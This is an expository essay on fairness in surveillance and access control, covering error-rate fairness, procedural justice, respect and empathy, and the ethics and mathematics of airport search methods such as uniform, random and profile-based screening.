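# Fairness as equal procedure, respect and empathy in the design of surveillance and access control

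## Four ideas of fairness and how they apply to surveillance and access control

Fairness in surveillance and access control concerns how systems that watch people, or decide whom to let in, ought to treat those people. Surveillance here means collecting personal information through cameras, scanners, databases or officials. Access control means any system that decides who may enter a place or use a service, from an airport checkpoint to a login page that compares a student's face with a stored photograph. Computer scientists studying the fairness of such systems have mostly looked at who gets the benefits, the burdens and the mistakes. Philosophers, lawyers and psychologists have also looked at how people are treated: whether everyone goes through the same procedure, whether the people running it respect those who go through it, and whether its designers thought about it from the position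 of the person in front of the camera.

A single mistake can show how the four ideas differ. An airport scanner raises an alarm for a traveller who is carrying nothing prohibited. An officer searches her in full view of the queue and lets her go after twenty minutes without explanation. She could complain that the scanner flags people from her group more often than it flags other people. She could complain that the officer waved through the man ahead of her after the same alarm, so the two of them were not held to the same rules. She could also complain that the search humiliated her, or that nobody who planned the checkpoint considered what it is like for someone in her position.

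These complaints involve four ideas: distributive fairness, equal process (the part of procedural fairness that requires the same steps for everyone), respect and empathy. An airport can satisfy one and fail the others. For example, it could retune its scanner to stop every group equally often and still search people from every group in front of the queue.

Mulligan, Kroll, Kohli and colleagues (2019), in *This Thing Called Fairness*, found that lawyers, computer scientists and social scientists use "fairness" in all of these senses and several more, often without noticing that they disagree. They proposed the Fairness Analytic, a set of questions for people from different fields to work through together when they plan or dispute a system. It covers what fairness is for, how it relates to society, what violates it, what it protects, who provides it, and in what context. Respect and empathy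 are listed among the purposes of fairness, and "unequal process" is listed with "unequal outcomes" among the ways of violating it. For a checkpoint, the most useful of their questions is whether the system is the scanner alone, the scanner with its operator, or the whole organisation with the law behind it. An audit of the scanner's software could confirm the traveller's first complaint but would miss the third, because the humiliation happened outside the software.

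### Shares and error rates

Distributive fairness is fairness in who gets which benefits, burdens or errors. Nearly every passenger benefits from the safer flights that a checkpoint provides, so disputes tend to be about the burdens and errors. A scanner can raise a false alarm over someone who carries nothing prohibited, or miss someone who carries a prohibited item. The false alarm rate is the number of people the system wrongly flags divided by the number it should not flag. The miss rate is the number it wrongly passes divided by the number it should flag. A system has equal error rates when each rate is the same for every group, a condition computer scientists call equalized odds.

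Here is an invented day at a checkpoint.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travellers carrying nothing prohibited | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, wrongly stopped | 500 | 200 |
| **False alarm rate** | **5%** | **10%** |
| Travellers carrying a prohibited item | 100 | 40 |
| Of these, caught | 80 | 32 |
| **Miss rate** | **20%** | **20%** |
| Share of all alarms that are false | 86% | 86% |

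Group A has more false alarms in total, but only because more of its members fly. An innocent member of group B is twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* departs from standard usage and divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the total number flagged, which gives the figure in the last row. That figure is the same for both groups, so it doesn't show the extra burden on group B. It is still useful, especially to the officer, who needs to judge how far to trust an alarm.

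A checkpoint cannot in general make all of these figures equal at once, and the reason takes one line of arithmetic:

false alarm rate = (carriers ÷ innocent travellers) × (share of carriers caught) × (false alarms ÷ correct alarms)

The numbers of carriers and correct alarms cancel, so the equation holds for any scanner that catches at least one carrier. It gives a false alarm rate of 0.01 × 0.8 × 6.25, or 5 percent, for group A and 0.02 × 0.8 × 6.25, or 10 percent, for group B. The scanner catches the same share of carriers in both groups, and its alarms are equally likely to be correct. The false alarm rate is twice as high in group B only because carriers are twice as common there. Suppose the airport now stops only 100 innocent members of group B while still catching 32 carriers. The false alarm rates then match, but 76 percent of the alarms in group B are false against 86 percent in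 group A, so an alarm is more likely to be correct in group B. When the groups differ in this way, only a scanner that never raises a false alarm can have the same catch rate, false alarm rate and share of correct alarms in both.

Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Chouldechova proved general versions of this result in 2016, during a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score the risk that an arrestee will offend again. The newsroom ProPublica had found that, among people in one Florida county who were not re-arrested within two years, COMPAS had rated Black people high-risk at nearly twice the rate of white people. The vendor, Northpointe, replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk of re-arrest whatever the person's race. Both claims were correct, and Mulligan and colleagues observe that the two sides agreed about how the tool performed but disagreed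 about what fairness requires. They add that Northpointe's measure serves judges, who want scores they can interpret, while ProPublica's serves arrestees, who want protection from a false high-risk label.

Error rates also have a practical weakness at a checkpoint, because nobody there counts the carriers the scanner missed. The miss rate is therefore a guess unless the airport sends testers through with hidden items. The false alarm rate is easier to estimate, since almost everyone who passes through is innocent. The traveller's complaint depends on this rate, but she can't establish it alone. She knows only about her own alarm, and only somebody with the records of thousands of passengers can tell whether it is part of a pattern.

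### Procedure

Equal acceptance rates do not guarantee equal treatment, as Mulligan and colleagues show with a deliberately perverse rule. Suppose a model accepts 80 percent of men after weighing their characteristics. A designer can match that rate for women by drawing a random number from one to ten for each woman and rejecting her if it is nine or ten. Someone who objects to this is objecting to the procedure, because women face a different and arbitrary rule even though the rates are equal.

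Whether a fair procedure guarantees a fair result depends on the kind of case, and Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes three. In perfect procedural justice, there is an independent standard for the right outcome and a procedure certain to reach it. *Procedural justice* (2015), an entry in the Cambridge Rawls Lexicon, summarises his example, in which one person cuts a cake, the other chooses a piece, and each gets at least half by their own estimate. In imperfect procedural justice, there is a right outcome but no procedure certain to produce it. Rawls's example is the criminal trial, which should convict the guilty and acquit the innocent but sometimes fails to, even when everyone follows the law carefully. Pure procedural justice covers cases with no independently right outcome. If people place fair bets voluntarily and nobody cheats, the resulting distribution of money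 is fair, whatever it is, because of how it came about.

An airport search for weapons is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The traveller either has a weapon or doesn't, but no scanner gets this right every time. When a fair trial convicts an innocent person, Rawls says the injustice "springs from no human fault" but from an unlucky combination of circumstances. This is only partly true when a scanner stops an innocent traveller. Whoever sets the scanner's sensitivity knows roughly how many innocent people it will stop each day, and has chosen that number over a lower one that would let more weapons through.

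Choosing passengers by lot for an extra search comes closer to pure procedural justice. Nobody deserves to be picked, so the fairness of the choice depends on the fairness of the draw. Rawls adds that the procedure "must actually be carried out", so an officer who picks a passenger on a hunch cannot defend the choice by pointing out that a lottery might have produced the same name. The background must also be fair. A draw among the passengers in one queue does not make the choice fair if officials have already steered people into queues by their appearance.

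Rawls's scheme leaves open what makes the conduct of a search proper. In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed six rules by which people judge whether a procedure is fair. It should be consistent across people and over time, free from the bias of whoever runs it, and based on accurate information. It should also allow for the correction of bad decisions, represent the concerns of everyone it affects, and be ethical, meaning compatible with people's basic moral standards. The traveller's second complaint, about the man ahead of her, falls under consistency. She would also have a complaint under the rule of correction if no supervisor could overrule the officer, even if the officer had searched the man as well.

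The rules can also conflict. An instruction that every passenger must stand in the scanner with both arms above the head is consistent, but a passenger with a frozen shoulder cannot follow it. Consistency is a reason to refuse an exception, while representation is a reason to allow one. The maxim that one should treat like cases alike does not resolve the conflict, because the question is whether this passenger is a like case. *Fairness as Equal Concession* (Van Nood and Yeomans, 2021) makes this objection to the maxim generally. Someone who already knows which differences matter, and can judge them with confidence, learns nothing from it. For someone who does not know, it amounts only to a demand to justify unequal treatment. That is less than the maxim's admirers suppose, but it is still useful at a checkpoint, because an officer who must give a reason for searching one passenger and not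 another will find some reasons hard to state openly.

### Courtesy and explanation

Psychologists who study workplaces have divided fairness more finely. In 1987 Jerald Greenberg introduced the idea of organisational justice, which concerns how employees judge their employer's conduct. Researchers then commonly distinguished the fairness of outcomes, the fairness of procedures, and how people are treated during a decision about them. In 2001 Jason Colquitt tested a model that split treatment into two parts, and it fit the data significantly better than models with two or three parts in total. Its four parts are distributive and procedural fairness, much as above, and interpersonal and informational fairness. Interpersonal fairness means that those who carry out a procedure treat people with courtesy and dignity. Informational fairness means that people get a truthful and adequate explanation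 of the procedure and its result.

The last two can easily occur separately. An officer can be charming but explain nothing, or recite the regulation accurately and in full while barking at the passenger to hurry up. Colquitt found that the four parts also predict different things about employees, such as their commitment to the organisation and their compliance with its rules, which is some reason to treat them separately. Researchers broadly accept the distinction between outcomes and procedures, but they disagree more about whether officials' behaviour is separate from procedure or part of it.

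All of this research measures how people feel about their treatment, so it cannot show whether the treatment was fair. A passenger whom an officer picked out because of her surname may still leave content if the officer was courteous. Critics of the field warn against mistaking a worker's perception of just treatment for just treatment itself. The warning also applies to travellers, who usually know less than workers do about how the institution reached its decision.

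### Respect and empathy

Respect here means acting in a way that gives proper weight to the fact that someone is a person. It does not require admiring them. It overlaps with interpersonal fairness but is broader, because a designer can fail to show respect without ever meeting a passenger. If a procedure requires people to undress behind a screen that does not reach the floor, polite staff cannot make it respectful. Philosophers disagree about what proper weight means. *This Thing Called Fairness* divides the matter into several purposes, including individuality (nobody views the person as a statistic), dignity (the person can participate), and respect itself, which it describes as the presentation and recognition of the self.

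Some philosophers go further and base fairness as a whole on respect. *Weapons of moral construction* (2022), a paper on algorithmic decisions, argues that fairness has a distributive dimension and a "socio-relational" one, and that its components are fair equality of opportunity, an equal right to justification, and fair equality of relationship. All of them rest on the need to respect people "both as persons and as particular individuals". At a checkpoint, these two demands can require different things. Applying a uniform rule treats a traveller as a person, while listening when she explains that a metal plate in her hip set off the alarm treats her as a particular individual. On this account she is also entitled to reasons, so the silence at the end of her search wronged her regardless of what the search found.

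Empathy means taking another person's point of view, whether or not one shares their feelings. In the Fairness Analytic it means, more specifically, recognizing that people have unequal starting points and capacities. The psychologists' scheme has no separate category for empathy. Leventhal's rule of representation comes closest, but an institution can represent people's concerns by giving them a seat on a committee without anyone on the committee imagining another person's point of view.

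Van Nood and Yeomans include the other person's viewpoint in their definition of fairness. Following the philosopher Christopher McMahon, they start from the fact that everyone in a cooperative arrangement would like it arranged somewhat differently and has to give something up. The arrangement is fair when these concessions are equal, with each party measuring its own concession from its own perspective. A two-minute search may mildly bore one passenger but ruin the rest of the day for another who has survived an assault. Their concessions are unequal even though the searches take the same time, and a planner won't find this out without asking. Van Nood and Yeomans accept that there is no neutral standpoint from which to add up the concessions. People therefore have to keep revising their judgments as perspectives and circumstances change, and they make progress mostly by resolving particular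 complaints of unfairness, which won't satisfy a checkpoint designer who wants a specification to build to.

Their account also differs from Rawls's on how to imagine being in another person's position. Rawls asked people to choose principles for society from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know what place they would have in it. Van Nood and Yeomans object that this seems to assume people share a set of basic wants beneath differences of religion or gender, and that even people who share such wants may rank them differently. A planner who tries to imagine being any passenger may only imagine someone like himself.

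### What the language of shares leaves out

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young raised a deeper objection to thinking about fairness in terms of shares. Income can be divided into amounts, but rights, opportunities and power cannot, because they consist in what people may do in relation to one another and in the social processes that maintain those relations. People who treat them as goods to be divided will compare shares and overlook those processes, particularly who makes the decisions.

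Young replaced fair shares with two values, self-development and self-determination. Self-development is the chance to learn and use one's skills, and to express one's experience, in settings where others recognise it. Self-determination is the chance to take part in deciding the conditions one lives under. In Young's terms, institutions oppress people when they systematically block self-development, and dominate them when they block self-determination. Naudts (2024) applies this argument to data-driven systems in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*. Naudts argues that regulators have focused on whether these systems produce just outputs, and have treated questions of justice as local problems of distribution with a technical fix. Naudts points out that a system may give people a good material outcome and still misrepresent them.

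In the invented checkpoint example, the argument concerns the decisions behind the table. Someone other than the passengers decided that the airport needed this scanner, what would count as a prohibited item, how sensitive the machine should be, and which groups the auditors would compare. If the airport lowers the false alarm rate for group B to 5 percent, passengers in that group are better off, but the same people still make these decisions.

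Someone who thinks in terms of distribution can reply that if power is one of the goods to be distributed, an unequal say in running the checkpoint is itself an unfair share. Rawls counted rights, liberties and the prerogatives of authority among the goods that a just society has to distribute, and treated a sense of one's own worth as a very important one. Young answers that treating power as such a good describes it badly, as something people hold rather than something they exercise over each other. This part of the dispute is partly about words. Rawls is also harder to criticize on this point than he looks, because he separated allocative justice, the division of a fixed stock among known individuals, from the question of whether institutions are just. He held that one cannot judge a distribution in isolation from the system that produced it. A table of error rates for one scanner is much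 closer to allocative justice, so Rawls himself would have found it incomplete.

Errors still need to be counted, despite Young's objection. A count of errors exposed the pattern in COMPAS. Even a traveller with a full say in how the airport is run would need such a count to learn that the scanner treats her group worse.

### Complaints that involve no comparison

The traveller's first two complaints compare her with someone else, either another group or the man ahead of her. Her third does not, because the search would have humiliated her even if she had been the only passenger that day. The philosopher Joel Feinberg drew this distinction for justice in general in 1974. Justice means giving people their due. Feinberg called it comparative when what a person is due depends on how others fare, and non-comparative when what others get is irrelevant.

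Scholars disagree about whether non-comparative complaints are about fairness at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some consider fairness comparative by nature and would treat these complaints as matters of justice instead. American constitutional law has a roughly similar division. Courts mostly handle complaints about being treated worse than others under the equal protection clause, and complaints about being treated worse than anyone should be under the due process clause. There is some reason to use "fairness" narrowly. If every wrong an institution does to a person counts as unfair, then calling a checkpoint unfair conveys little more than disapproval, and the people who run it can't tell what to change.

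However, people also call treatment unfair without comparing it with how others were treated. Lawyers assess due process in terms of fairness, as Mulligan and colleagues note, and they include in it the chance to see and answer the evidence. A defendant who had no hearing calls the trial unfair without finding out whether other defendants had one. The encyclopedia lists further complaints of this kind against algorithms: that they are inaccurate, that they judge a person by the features of a group, that no human being makes the decision, and that nobody can explain it. It discusses them all without settling whether they are strictly about fairness.

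The distinction matters because the two sorts of complaint call for different remedies. An airport can answer a purely comparative complaint by treating everybody else worse. If the officer had also searched the man ahead of her and the rest of the queue in the same degrading way, the traveller's second complaint would have lost its basis and her third would have applied to everyone. Under a test of fairness made up only of comparisons, that would be an improvement. The complaint about empathy can be comparative or not, depending on the theory behind it. The complaint that nobody considered her position involves no comparison, but if fairness means equal concession, her complaint is that she gave up more than others did.

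### Gary Marx's questions for surveillance

In *An Ethics For The New Surveillance*, the sociologist Gary Marx (1998) tried to turn such considerations into something a planner could use. He started from a gap in the principles of fair information practice, which a US government department drafted in 1973. Those principles require an organisation to keep its records accurate and safe and to use them only for the stated purpose, but they offer no criteria for deciding whether a way of collecting the information is acceptable. This hardly matters for a name and address on a form, but it matters a good deal for a urine test or a hidden camera.

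Marx proposed 29 questions for judging surveillance. Five are about the means, such as whether the technique does harm, crosses a personal boundary without permission or produces invalid results. Fourteen are about the context of data collection, and ten are about the data's use, including whether the goal is legitimate and whether cheaper means exist. The same technique can do well on some questions and badly on others. Marx finds a body search before a flight easier to justify than the same search by a merchant, because the flight search serves the community and presumably the passenger too, while the merchant's search directly serves neither the community nor the person searched.

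Four of the questions about context bear directly on the traveller's complaints.

| Marx's question | Put to the checkpoint | Idea of fairness behind it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden rule | Would those who ordered the search and those who carry it out accept it themselves, under the same conditions? | Empathy, in a limited form |
| Equal application | Do the rules cover everyone, or only those with less power to resist? | Equal process |
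| Human review | Does a person examine the machine's result? | Procedural fairness (accuracy, correction) and respect for the individual |
| Right to challenge | Can the traveller dispute the result or put her own account on record? | Procedural fairness (a chance to be heard, an appeal) |

The golden rule is a useful check on officials who would never accept their own procedures for themselves, but it is too weak a check on some others. An official whose body has never set off a scanner may sincerely agree to walk through it every day without learning anything about the people it stops. Fuller empathy would require the official to imagine the search as those people experience it.

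Marx's question about equal application is whether executives take the same drug tests as other employees. If people must accept something unpleasant for the common good, it seems fairer for everyone to share it than for the burden to fall on those least able to refuse. But Marx values equality here mainly as a means to an end, since people with influence are likely to object to a bad practice once it affects them. "The equal application of questionable means can hardly be cause for celebration," Marx writes, explaining in a footnote that testing every employee satisfies equality but violates the principle that there should be some reasonable ground for suspicion before anyone crosses a personal border. In Feinberg's terms, equal process answers the comparative complaint but creates non-comparative ones by widening the search to people whom nobody suspects.

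Marx, writing in 1998, calls human review vital because machines strip data of context and their hardware and software can fail. A person can see that the object on the screen is an insulin pump. But human review can also treat people unequally. In a 2019 study by Albright, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, judges could follow or override bail recommendations based on risk scores. They were more likely to override them against Black defendants, by demanding cash bail where the recommendation did not call for it. A reviewer who corrects a machine's mistakes can also undermine the consistency that was the machine's main merit, and when the traveller complained about the man ahead of her, she was objecting to an officer's discretion.

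The right to challenge depends on informational fairness, specifically the right of inspection, since nobody can dispute a finding they have not seen. The

 speed of an appeal also matters. One that takes six weeks comes too late to save a flight, though it may correct a record that would otherwise lead to the same search on the next trip.

Consent is harder to secure at a checkpoint than the list may suggest. Marx describes a sign at a Canadian airline telling passengers that they did not have to submit to a search if they chose not to board. Marx boarded to avoid spending days in a car or on a train, and calls the claim that the search was voluntary "disingenuous in the extreme". In much of access control, people likewise agree to a check because they need what lies behind it, so their agreement is weak evidence that the check is fair.

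A reviewer of the article complained that Marx gave no formal argument for the principles and mixed first principles with appeals to consequences. Marx conceded most of this but replied that in matters so varied "an imperfect compass" is more useful than a detailed map. Marx places the Kantian value of respect for the dignity of the person above the others, and this includes treating people fairly by applying valid measures to everyone. The more of the questions a practice satisfies, the more ethical it is likely to be, but Marx does not claim that the questions carry equal weight. A planner therefore cannot use the list to decide whether a good appeals procedure makes up for a degrading search.

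It also covers distribution between groups only briefly. Marx acknowledges that the emphasis is on the individual more than the group, and although he calls a pattern of systematic errors particularly troubling, none of the 29 questions is about whether errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. The invented checkpoint could apply its rules to everyone, have an officer review each alarm and hear every appeal, and still have a scanner that stops innocent members of group B twice as often as innocent members of group A.

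## Airport searches: everyone alike, at random, or by profile

An airport can search every passenger the same way, choose some at random for a closer search, or choose them by profile, a set of traits thought to predict risk. Most airports mix these methods. In the United States, as Gersema (2017) describes, everyone shows an identity document and walks through a detector, and officers then select some people for a second round that may include a pat-down. Equal procedure is harder to maintain in that selection, because passengers do not all pose the same risk and the airport may have some information about who poses more.

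### Treating unlike risks alike

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argues that fairness can mean ignoring real differences between people. Every airline passenger puts a bag through the scanner, although some are much less likely than others to be carrying anything prohibited. People tend to see this as a model of fairness, and to suspect unfairness when an airport screens high-risk passengers more heavily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this argument with the common view that fairness means responding to real differences. The philosopher Benjamin Eva, for example, starts from the intuition that two groups should not get the same risk rating when one really poses a greater risk.

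Schauer reached this view even though he mostly defended generalisation. A careful driver who buys a sports car pays a premium that reflects how other sports-car owners drive, and most people accept this. He saw equal treatment as a generalisation too. Harvard Magazine's *Profiling, Good and Bad* (2004) quotes him as saying that it "ignores real differences—and consequently comes at a price." His later paper *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* makes a similar point about courts, which follow precedent by treating a new case like an old one even when the two are not alike.

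According to the philosophy instructor Gary Jason, who reviewed Schauer's book in 2004, Schauer admitted that counting Middle Eastern ethnicity would make passenger screening significantly more effective. He still opposed it because officers would probably give such a visible trait too much weight, and the burden would fall mainly on young men of Middle Eastern appearance. He also thought that avoiding ethnic profiling would usually mean passengers had to arrive at the airport perhaps thirty minutes earlier, and would not lead to deaths.

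Jason found this unpersuasive. He suggested that airports could give officers a list of factors with fixed weights, including ethnicity, and search whoever scored highest. He also asked what would follow if searching everyone took twelve extra hours and led airlines to cancel half their flights. Fixed weights would prevent overuse, since no officer could increase them, but the same young men would still bear the burden. Jason accepted this and thought it arguably worth it if it saved lives. Neither the half hour nor the twelve hours was measured. Airports already manage to scan every bag, but they could hardly pat down every passenger thoroughly. Schauer's argument therefore supports a light search of everyone better than a heavy one.

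Critics of equal searches argue that they waste effort on people who pose no threat and burden those people needlessly. The writer Sam Harris made this argument after watching security staff search an elderly couple, and recommended that staff focus on Muslims and anyone who might look Muslim. In *The Trouble with Airport Profiling*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier replied that he would accept profiling if it caught more threats at a lower cost, but argued that at airports it does not.

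The objection is harder to answer when it appeals to each person's own risk instead of religion. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* reports that police officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40 percent of the time. Had they frisked only people with a high probability of carrying a weapon, they could have found almost as many weapons with far fewer frisks, particularly of minorities. Insisting on equal searches can thus leave a disadvantaged group worse off than basing searches on good predictions of risk.

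But police find weapons often enough to learn what predicts them. Airports almost never find an attacker, so they have little to learn from. Officers who check arriving passengers for biosecurity risks, such as food that might carry pests, have more to learn from. *Statistical profiling to predict the biosecurity risk presented by non-compliant international passengers* (2017) reports that these officers' own selections were about 1.3 times as efficient as random ones. That is a modest gain for experienced staff looking for something fairly common.

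### Why a lottery counts as equal process

When an airport selects passengers to search at random, one has her bag unpacked while the next walks on. The outcomes differ, but both passengers had the same chance of being searched, and nothing about either of them influenced the selection.

The fact that a scoring formula uses the same weights for everyone is a weak defence of profiling, because almost any rule can be worded to cover everybody. William Press, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, compared racial profiling to stopping and breathalysing people named Patrick more often than other drivers, in the university's *Racial Profiling to Limit Terror Attacks Is Fundamentally Flawed* (2010). Officers could apply that rule consistently to every driver. A better test is to imagine two passengers swapping names, ages and tickets. Their chances of being searched would stay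 the same in a lottery but might change under a profile, because a profile can treat people differently based on who they are. Being picked by lottery also implies no suspicion of the passenger.

Truly random selection is hard to carry out. In *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025), a security director recalls that picking every nth person "seemed to result in unintentional profiling". A guard can lose count, or start again when someone catches their eye. Some venues let a device choose instead. Visitors may touch a pad that sometimes signals additional screening, or a hidden counter in the metal detector may set off random alarms. The pad is better for informational fairness, since the visitor can see that she was picked by chance. With the hidden counter, she has to trust the guard's explanation, and a random alarm looks much like a real one.

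Security managers also want searches to be random so that attackers cannot predict them, a goal that has little to do with fairness. The study notes that tightening security because of secret intelligence might count as "random" in this sense. Searches could be unpredictable to every attacker and still fall mostly on one group, so unpredictability does not guarantee equal process.

People do not necessarily consider random searches as fair as searching everyone. *Increasing the deterrence of airport security checks by managing expectations through communication* (Bearth, Hofer and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment by Scurich and John in which participants thought random checks more convenient, but universal checks fairer and safer. Bearth and colleagues then asked 510 people to imagine smuggling a parcel through a fictional airport. Those whose airport used random checks at busy times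 rated their chance of success at about 6 on an 11-point scale, compared with about 4.8 for those whose airport checked everyone, but they did not report being significantly less deterred. In these studies, passengers who are not selected go unchecked, which departs further from searching everyone than randomly selecting passengers for a second search after everyone has had the first.

### Press's square-root result

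Even if an airport knew exactly how likely each traveller was to be an attacker, searching people in proportion to that likelihood would, under certain assumptions, work no better than picking them at random. William Press showed this in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009).

Exactly one of *N* travellers is the attacker, and traveller *i* is the attacker with probability *pᵢ*. At each check the airport picks one person, choosing traveller *i* with probability *qᵢ*. It keeps no record of whom it has cleared, so it may pick the same innocent person again. If traveller *i* is the attacker, officers need 1/*qᵢ* checks on average to reach that person, just as a die needs six throws on average to show a six. Weighting each case by its probability gives

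expected checks = *p₁*/*q₁* + *p₂*/*q₂* + … + *p_N*/*q_N*

The sum is *N* whether the airport picks travellers uniformly, so that every *q* is 1/*N*, or in proportion to risk, so that every *q* equals its *p* and each term is 1. In *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations*, Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013) use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to prove that the sum can never be less than (√*p₁* + √*p₂* + … + √*p_N*)², and that it reaches this minimum only when each *q* is proportional to the square root of *p*. A traveller nine times as likely as another to be the attacker should therefore be searched three times as often.

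In an example with ten travellers, one suspect has a 0.55 probability of being the attacker, and each of the other nine has a probability of 0.05. The square roots of these ten probabilities add up to about 2.75, and the square of that sum is about 7.6.

| Rule for each check | Chance of picking the suspect | Chance of picking each other traveller | Average checks until capture | Chance of capture at the first check |
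| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| In proportion to *p* | 55% | 5% | 10 | 32.5% |
| In proportion to √*p* | 27% | 8% | 7.6 | 18% |
| Always the suspect | 100% | 0% | No finite average | 55% |

If the suspect is guilty, proportional selection needs only 1.8 checks on average. If one of the others is guilty, it needs an average of 20, and 11 of those are searches of the innocent suspect. In that case, officers would search the suspect an average of once under uniform selection and a little over three times under the square-root rule. Press identified these repeated searches of one innocent person as the inefficiency, and that person would complain about them too.

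The result assumes that the probabilities are correct and don't change, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn the profile and recruit someone who doesn't fit it. The basic version also assumes that a search always recognises the attacker and never mistakes an innocent person for one.

The airport must also ignore whom it has already searched. Press contrasts this "democratic" search with an "authoritarian" one, in which a government lists everyone and checks each person once. With ten people and no profile, working through the list lowers the average to 5.5 checks, fewer than the square-root rule needs even with a perfect profile. Putting the suspect first lowers it to 3.25. An airport has a good reason to ignore past searches, though, since someone who was unarmed on Monday may be armed on Friday.

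The formula's biggest problem for an airport is that it counts checks until capture, as if the attacker could pass through any number of them without doing harm. In *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2012) objected that someone carrying a bomb has to be stopped the first time. The last column of the table shows that if officers get only one check, always searching the suspect is best and uniform selection is worst. Meng worked through a larger example, with 880 passengers at three levels of risk and enough staff to search 220 of them. The attacker escapes 75 percent of the time under uniform selection, 33.75 percent under the square-root rule and 15 percent if officers search the riskiest 220.

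Meng did not offer this as an argument for profiling, and warned that attackers may game any rule that treats people unequally. Uniform selection also does better in Meng's analysis when the government has many chances to catch someone. As the number of checks grows, the rule that makes escape least likely approaches uniform selection, and the square-root rule performs worse than both.

Uniform selection also has the advantage of not depending on an accurate profile. If the airport is mistaken about the suspect and all ten travellers are equally likely to be the attacker, uniform selection still takes 10 checks on average, while the square-root rule takes about 11.5 and proportional selection about 18. Press has stressed this robustness, along with ease of use, in arguing for uniform random selection in practice.

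The mathematics supports only limited conclusions about fairness. Where Press's assumptions hold, it rules out the argument that heavy profiling must catch attackers faster. It also shows that, in that setting, equal process would take 2.4 more checks than the best rule for these ten travellers. Where an attacker has only one chance to strike, the disadvantage of equal process is far greater, and mathematics cannot settle whether it is worth accepting. The square-root rule is not equal process either, since it picks the suspect more than three times as often as anyone else. Press told Scientific American's *Face Value* that such weak profiling would not be worth the social harm, a moral judgement that someone could reject while accepting the whole proof.

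### What travellers would give up for equal treatment

Nguyen, Rosoff and John (2017), in *Valuing Equal Protection in Aviation Security Screening*, tried to measure how much passengers value equal process. In 2013 they recruited 222 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and asked them to choose between airlines. One airline screened all passengers the same way. The other gave everyone a quick check, then selected some for a more intensive one. The researchers randomly assigned each respondent to one of three versions of the second airline, which selected people for the intensive check at random, for nervous behaviour, or by demographic traits such as age, nationality and sex.

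The "equity premium" was what a respondent would sacrifice, in money, waiting time, convenience or safety, to avoid the airline that treated passengers differently. About half the respondents would pay up to $15, and about half would let up to two passengers with contraband per 100 board a flight. Among those asked about random selection, 60 to 80 percent would not give up any convenience or wait more than five extra minutes. Roughly 20 percent of respondents would make significant sacrifices, and 10 percent treated equal protection as a sacred value for which they would go to great lengths.

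The premium was higher when the airline selected by demographic traits than when it selected at random or by behaviour. Richard John, one of the researchers, said that people believe random selection is already equitable, which helps to explain why so few would give up much in the random version. Scurich and John's participants thought universal checks fairer, but they were judging whether to check everybody at all. People can prefer universal checks and still think random selection is fair enough that they would not give up much to avoid it.

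A small premium does not show that unequal screening is acceptable. The respondents made hypothetical choices online, and many may have expected someone else to get the second search. White and non-white respondents gave similar answers. Heather Rosoff, another of the researchers, attributed this to the question, which asked what people would give up for a fair policy for all passengers and did not lead them to think about their own ethnicity or experience. Women were 2.8 times as likely as men to support waiting fifteen minutes longer than usual, but the researchers did not investigate why. Surveys of passengers who have been searched, such as those at Ben-Gurion Airport, are better evidence of what being selected is like.

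People may also object to a practice without being willing to pay to end it. *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 53 percent of Americans called racial profiling unjustified as an airport security measure. Mogensen points out that few people mind if officers looking for drug couriers pay extra attention to passengers who buy tickets with cash, check no luggage and make short, frequent trips to cities known as drug sources. The fact that nobody chooses their race does not fully explain the difference, because nobody chooses their age either, and many people accept that young men pay more for car insurance.

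Mogensen concludes that judging people statistically by traits they did not choose is always unfair, but only mildly so by itself. It becomes a serious injustice when it belongs to a larger pattern of similar acts that together do great harm. Mogensen had American police and Black citizens in mind. Applied to airports, the argument implies that the same extra search can wrong one passenger much more than another, depending on how often other officials single each of them out, which staff could not learn from the checkpoint's own records.

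Respondents in the equity premium experiment viewed selection by behaviour much as they viewed random selection. John called the validity of behavioural selection unclear. There is some encouraging evidence from the City of London, where police officers in a programme called Project Servator train to spot suspicious behaviour. *A comparison of Project Servator and routine stop and search outcomes* looked only at searches that officers based on behaviour alone. The odds of a positive outcome were 3.7 times as high in 175 Servator searches as in 1,098 routine ones. This suggests that some officers read behaviour better than others. It does not show how either group would compare with random selection, and a street search is a different task from watching a queue of people who may be nervous about flying.

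### Paid and vetted fast lanes

American airports also use profiles to pick out people who need less checking. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints, offers a faster lane called PreCheck to travellers who apply, pass a background check and pay a fee. By 2017 more than two million people had joined, and the agency said membership cut the wait in line by at least five minutes. In the equity premium experiment, most respondents asked about random selection would not wait more than five extra minutes for the sake of equality.

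A background check has some bearing on risk, so Eva's intuition can justify the lighter search that follows, but the fee has no bearing on risk. Two travellers with equally clean records go through different procedures if only one of them has paid, and help with the cost often goes to the better-off traveller. Rosen (2026), in *7 ways to get free or discounted TSA PreCheck*, explains how people can get PreCheck at a discount or for free through the right credit card, airline status or frequent-flyer membership. The same perks can cover Clear+, a private subscription for a faster identity check.

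In September 2026 the TSA gave vetted travellers a benefit beyond a shorter queue. "Gateside by TSA PreCheck", introduced at 13 airports, let members go through security even when they were not flying, so they could wait with a relative at the gate while non-members had to say goodbye at the checkpoint. Cooper (2026), citing some of the airports involved, reports in *TSA scales back PreCheck benefit announced just weeks ago* that the agency had scaled the programme back by mid-October. Scripps News' *TSA scales back program that lets non-travelers access airport gates* (2026) adds that the TSA did not say why. Ending a perk is not a serious wrong, but informational fairness means the agency should give a reason, particularly when people have paid to join.

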